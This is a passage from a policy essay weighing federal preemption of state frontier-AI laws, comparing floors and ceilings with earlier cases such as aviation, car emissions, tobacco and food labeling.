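But a rule on frontier models spreads its benefits across states as well as its costs. A safeguard that stops a model from helping someone make a biological weapon protects Ohio as much as California. Whether a state demands too much or too little therefore depends on its share of the benefits and costs. California has a reason to be lenient, because it would lose jobs and tax revenue if developers left. A state with no developers has less to lose and might demand more than the country would want.

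A model's national reach is also a reason for a federal floor, just as the movement of guns across state lines was. A federal minimum would protect people in every state from the weak rules of the most lenient one, where most of them cannot vote. National reach supports a ceiling only if the concern is that one state's rules will be too strict.

Congress could wait to see whether such a state appears. In 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically modified food. Many experts thought the labels would confuse customers, and about half the states were considering similar ones. Less than a month after Vermont's law took effect, President Obama signed a federal law that replaced it with a far weaker standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that history supports overriding a lone state only when its rule is flawed and could become the national standard.

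Ball and Rozenshtein think waiting is too risky, because companies make investment decisions years ahead and even a short delay could hurt the country's position in AI. Their concern applied well to SB 1047, which, as they describe it, would have made developers give "reasonable assurance" under oath that a model could not cause mass casualties or $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure. It applies less well to the current state laws, because they let developers set their own limits.

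### Conflicting duties

Suppose one state required developers to remove detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses from their models, and another required models sold to hospitals to have it. No single model could satisfy both laws. A national rule would prevent such conflicts, and it would be easier to write before states had committed to opposite policies.

The three state frontier laws contain no such contradiction. Laws can also differ without conflicting, since a company that meets the stricter of two limits usually meets the other. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that differences between state laws have not usually been enough to justify preemption. The industry also had to be a national market, in which the savings from uniformity outweighed the value of local choice. They think model development meets that condition better than most uses of AI do.

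Real conflicts can also prompt Congress to act. In *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, written for the Center for American Progress, Alvarez (2025) gives the example of Section 230, which resolved a disagreement among courts in the 1990s about when online platforms were liable for their users' posts. Alvarez also blames the current patchwork partly on technology companies, which opposed federal privacy bills that would have given them uniform rules.

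The privacy example also weakens her argument, because Congress debated the subject for years and still passed no comprehensive law. Bullock, who favors narrow preemption in stages, acknowledges that Congress, now polarized, may find that approach harder than it did in the 20th century. A conflict between state AI laws could therefore persist. If Congress set a floor, it could prepare for such a conflict by letting a federal agency override a state duty that made it impossible to obey another state's law.

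### Expertise and classified information

California had a budget deficit of about $60 billion when Ball and Rozenshtein wrote, and they doubted that the state could recruit the specialists SB 1047 called for if it paid them government salaries. They also pointed out that state legislators cannot see classified intelligence. An official deciding whether a model's answers would help someone build a weapon may need to know what foreign governments or terrorists can already do.

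The federal government can also support a much larger staff than almost any state could. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) employs thousands of scientists and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear site.

Glicksman and Levy reply that superior expertise mainly justifies a federal role in producing information and sharing it with the states. Once both governments have the same facts, a state may reasonably weigh them differently. The federal government also has more resources on nearly every subject, so the argument from expertise would justify federal control of almost everything.

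Classified information is an exception, because the government can't simply send it to 50 legislatures. This is a good reason for federal agencies to run the tests for weapons-related abilities. But a state doesn't need classified information to require a published safety framework or prompt notice of an incident, so secrecy is a poor reason to stop it from doing so.

The federal government must also have enough expertise for others to rely on. In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins thought the United States had a long way to go to match the technical capacity of Britain's AI Security Institute. They also warned that a single regulator can become a bottleneck, a common criticism of both the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Companies that want one national regulator so they can move faster may therefore not end up moving faster.

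### National security

States do not conduct foreign policy, and the Supreme Court has struck down state laws that interfered with it. One was a Massachusetts law that stopped state agencies from dealing with companies that did business in Burma. Another was a California law intended to make foreign insurers disclose records about policies held by Holocaust victims.

A state AI law could cause a similar problem. If a state had already imposed limits on American frontier developers, the United States could no longer offer those limits in negotiations with China. Glicksman and Levy accept that the need to bargain as one country can justify exclusive federal control. But when they examined state limits on greenhouse gases, they concluded that the effect on international negotiations would be marginal. Most state frontier duties would probably have an even smaller effect, because China gains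 nothing from requirements such as reporting incidents to Illinois. A state ban on training very large models would be a more serious concern.

State law has a role even in nuclear power. Federal law preempts state rules on radiation safety, but the Supreme Court has let California block new nuclear plants for economic reasons and has allowed injured people to sue under state law. National security can similarly justify federal control over particular decisions about frontier models without requiring Congress to preempt every state law that affects developers.

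### When uniformity is a good enough reason

Glicksman and Levy's test starts with the reason for having a federal law. They look for a collective action problem, in which each state acts sensibly in its own interest but the country ends up worse off. A ceiling makes sense if it solves that problem. They identify five common reasons for federal environmental law, and most support only a floor.

| Problem among the states | Likely result | Design it supports |
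|---|---|---|
| Pollution drifts into other states | Too little regulation | Floor |
| Each state waits for others to pay for research or enforcement | Too little regulation | Floor, except where the country must bargain as one |
| States weaken their rules to attract industry | Too little regulation | Floor |
| States push necessary but unwanted facilities elsewhere | Too much regulation | Ceiling |
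| States set different standards for mass-produced goods | High costs for makers and buyers nationwide | Ceiling, if uniformity is a main purpose of the law |

Radioactive waste is their example of overregulation. By the late 1970s only three states had disposal sites for low-level waste, although the whole country benefited from the power plants and hospitals that produced it. A state could set impossibly strict conditions for a new site and leave other states to handle the waste.

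Lower compliance costs alone are not enough to pass the test. Almost any federal rule would be cheaper to follow if it were the only one, so that argument would support a ceiling on every subject. Uniformity matters more for cars, which are mass-produced and cross state lines, than for power plants, which stay in one place and are mostly built to individual designs. The Clean Air Act accordingly has a ceiling for new cars, with an exception for California, and a floor for power plants.

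A frontier model, like a car, is one product for a national market, but the harm it might do could reach people anywhere, as climate change does. Glicksman and Levy saw little reason for federal law to stop states from setting stricter limits on power plants' greenhouse gas emissions. A state that did so would bear most of the cost and share the benefit with the world, so it had no incentive to go too far. This argument is weaker for AI, because a state that regulates a model can pass much of the cost to other states.

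The law review article *Does the Logic of Collective Action Explain Federalism Doctrine?* argues that collective action problems take too many forms to give courts a stable guide in federalism disputes. Congress has more freedom than a court to choose among reasonable answers, and it can choose different ones for different duties.

### Incident reports, audits and limits on release

The case for a ceiling is weakest for incident reports. A report to Illinois doesn't change the model that people use in Ohio, and it gives Illinois officials a chance to warn their own residents. A ceiling would mainly save paperwork, and a shared form could save most of that. The case is stronger for reports that explain how to reproduce a weapons-related ability, because every extra copy increases the chance of a leak. Congress could direct those details to one federal agency and a shorter notice to the states.

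When Illinois requires an audit of a model, Ohio benefits without paying for it, so too few states might require audits, which supports a federal minimum. But if a dozen states each required their own audit, the auditors might apply different technical standards, and one might demand a safeguard that another considered harmful. A single national standard for what auditors test would solve that problem, and Congress could set one without stopping states from ordering audits that federal law doesn't require.

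The case for a ceiling is strongest for limits on release. Much of the effect of a state ban on selling a model would fall on that state's residents, but a ban on training the model or publishing its weights would affect the whole country. Ball and Rozenshtein were especially concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download, copy and alter. Once a developer has published the weights, it cannot keep the model out of one state. Two states might also reach opposite conclusions about the same model, perhaps without seeing the classified evidence.

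One federal decision on release would therefore make sense, but only if a federal agency had the power to make it. The September Senate draft that Stan described combined such a power with an override of state AI laws. The power could justify overriding state limits on release, but not state laws on every other AI subject. If Congress barred state limits without creating a federal power, neither the states nor a federal agency could stop the release of a dangerous model.

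A ceiling on release decisions also need not end lawsuits by people harmed by a model. Levy and Glicksman analyzed damages suits separately from state regulations because courts and legislatures work differently. A court can award damages to a victim without deciding which models a developer may release.

### What Congress did with earlier technologies

Fu and Phillips-Robins studied how Congress divided authority over earlier technologies, including aircraft, cars, nuclear power and genetically modified food. They found that Congress preempted state law mainly to keep conflicting rules from fragmenting a national industry, to restrain a state that was setting policy for everyone, or to use federal expertise.

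Aviation illustrates the case for uniformity. Military and civilian aircraft once followed separate flight rules, and Congress created a single federal aviation agency in 1958 after a series of fatal collisions. Flight rules that changed at each state border would be dangerous and expensive.

The history of car emissions fits defensive preemption better. Carmakers opposed California's first limits in the early 1960s, then argued that California was a special case and that no national rule was needed. They asked for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states began considering their own limits.

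Congress has rarely preempted state law on a new technology without putting a federal rule in its place. Fu and Phillips-Robins also read a Supreme Court decision as allowing preemption only when federal law regulates private companies. On that reading, the 2025 moratorium would have raised a constitutional problem. Major preemption laws have usually had bipartisan support, and most have divided authority over a subject between the federal and state governments.

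This evidence comes from selected histories, so it shows a common pattern but not how often Congress departs from it. A federal replacement for state rules can also be weak, as the one that replaced Vermont's food labeling rules was. The 1990 federal bill on food labels in general turned out better. State officials had feared weak federal rules and distant enforcement, but Congress wrote tough rules and let the states enforce them. The first Bush administration, which had doubted the need for preemption, then supported the bill.

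Fu and Phillips-Robins concluded that model development was the strongest candidate for federal regulation, with transparency rules a natural place to start. They saw no need yet for broad preemption and thought state experiments with transparency could be useful in the meantime. They wrote before California enacted SB 53, but the conflict they were watching for has still not arisen.

The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 is the best precedent for preempting state law while also reducing federal regulation. Bullock accepts that this can be good policy. Congress deliberately chose "maximum reliance on competitive market forces" for fares and routes.

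Bullock points out that Congress made this decision after decades of experience with air travel, and that it covered a narrow set of rules. Many supporters of the 2025 AI moratorium, by contrast, said Congress would write federal rules later. Bullock objects that preempting state laws first would reduce the pressure on Congress to write those rules and prevent everyone from learning which state laws worked.

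The airline act also left federal flight safety rules in place, so the closest equivalent for AI would be a law that stopped states from controlling the price of a chatbot subscription but left safety regulation intact. Competition can lower fares, but it gives AI developers a reason to release models quickly, which may increase the risk of an accident. Dean Ball, who made the case for preemption with Rozenshtein in 2024, has since moved closer to the usual pattern. According to Bullock, Ball's 2025 proposal would create federal transparency duties slightly stronger than those in state law and, in exchange, preempt four listed categories of state law.

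### Where the comparison with public health is weak

Most tobacco and gun preemption involved states overruling their own cities and counties, so the number of smoking ordinances that preemption blocked is weak evidence of how many state AI laws a federal ceiling would block. The evidence about industry strategy is more relevant to AI, since AI companies also turned to a higher level of government when lower ones began to regulate them.

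The federal examples are fewer than those of states preempting city rules, but they are more relevant because Congress itself imposed the ceilings on cigarette warnings and menu labels. They show that a weak federal standard can last for many years, and that a bar on state rules can take effect long before anyone enforces the federal ones.

Public health harms were also easier to measure. Catastrophic AI harms are rare and uncertain, so a year without one does not show that a safety law worked. States may learn which procedures run properly, but the public health record therefore offers little reason to hope that they will discover which rules prevent catastrophes.

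This uncertainty makes any particular strict rule harder to defend. Governments could restrict smoking in bars without giving up much of value, while an unnecessary limit on frontier models could delay medical research and other benefits. But uncertainty also makes early rules more likely to be wrong, whether too strict or too lax. The 15-year wait for stronger cigarette warnings is therefore a more worrying precedent for AI than it would be for a subject lawmakers already understood well, and it supports Buzbee's case for floors.

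The evidence about guns crossing state borders applies only partly to AI. A model from a lenient state can reach people everywhere, as a gun can. But if its developer also does business in a strict state, that state's rules may improve the model for everyone, whereas a strict gun law in Illinois does not make guns sold in Indiana safer.

Frontier laws also cover far fewer companies than the national menu rule does. Tech Times named only OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind as subject to the twice-yearly audits in the June House draft. Large developers can manage several sets of state filings more easily than a chain with 20 restaurants can, so the patchwork argument is weaker for them. But one competent federal agency could supervise four developers closely, which makes a well-enforced ceiling more realistic than it was for restaurants.

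The small number of frontier developers also changes the politics. Local debates over smoking may have built support for wider laws because many towns had bars and restaurants, but few towns have a frontier developer. Developers still have an incentive to seek a weak ceiling, because the incentive depends on how much each of them would save. It may even be stronger, since a handful of companies can coordinate their lobbying more easily than thousands.

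Finally, tobacco, guns and menu labels are a poor sample for judging ceilings in general, because an industry sought preemption in all three cases. They can show how a ceiling fails, but not how often ceilings fail. The comparison should also include aviation, where a single federal system solved a deadly problem. But frontier AI does share the feature that makes the three public health cases unusual, because several leading developers have asked Congress to preempt state law.
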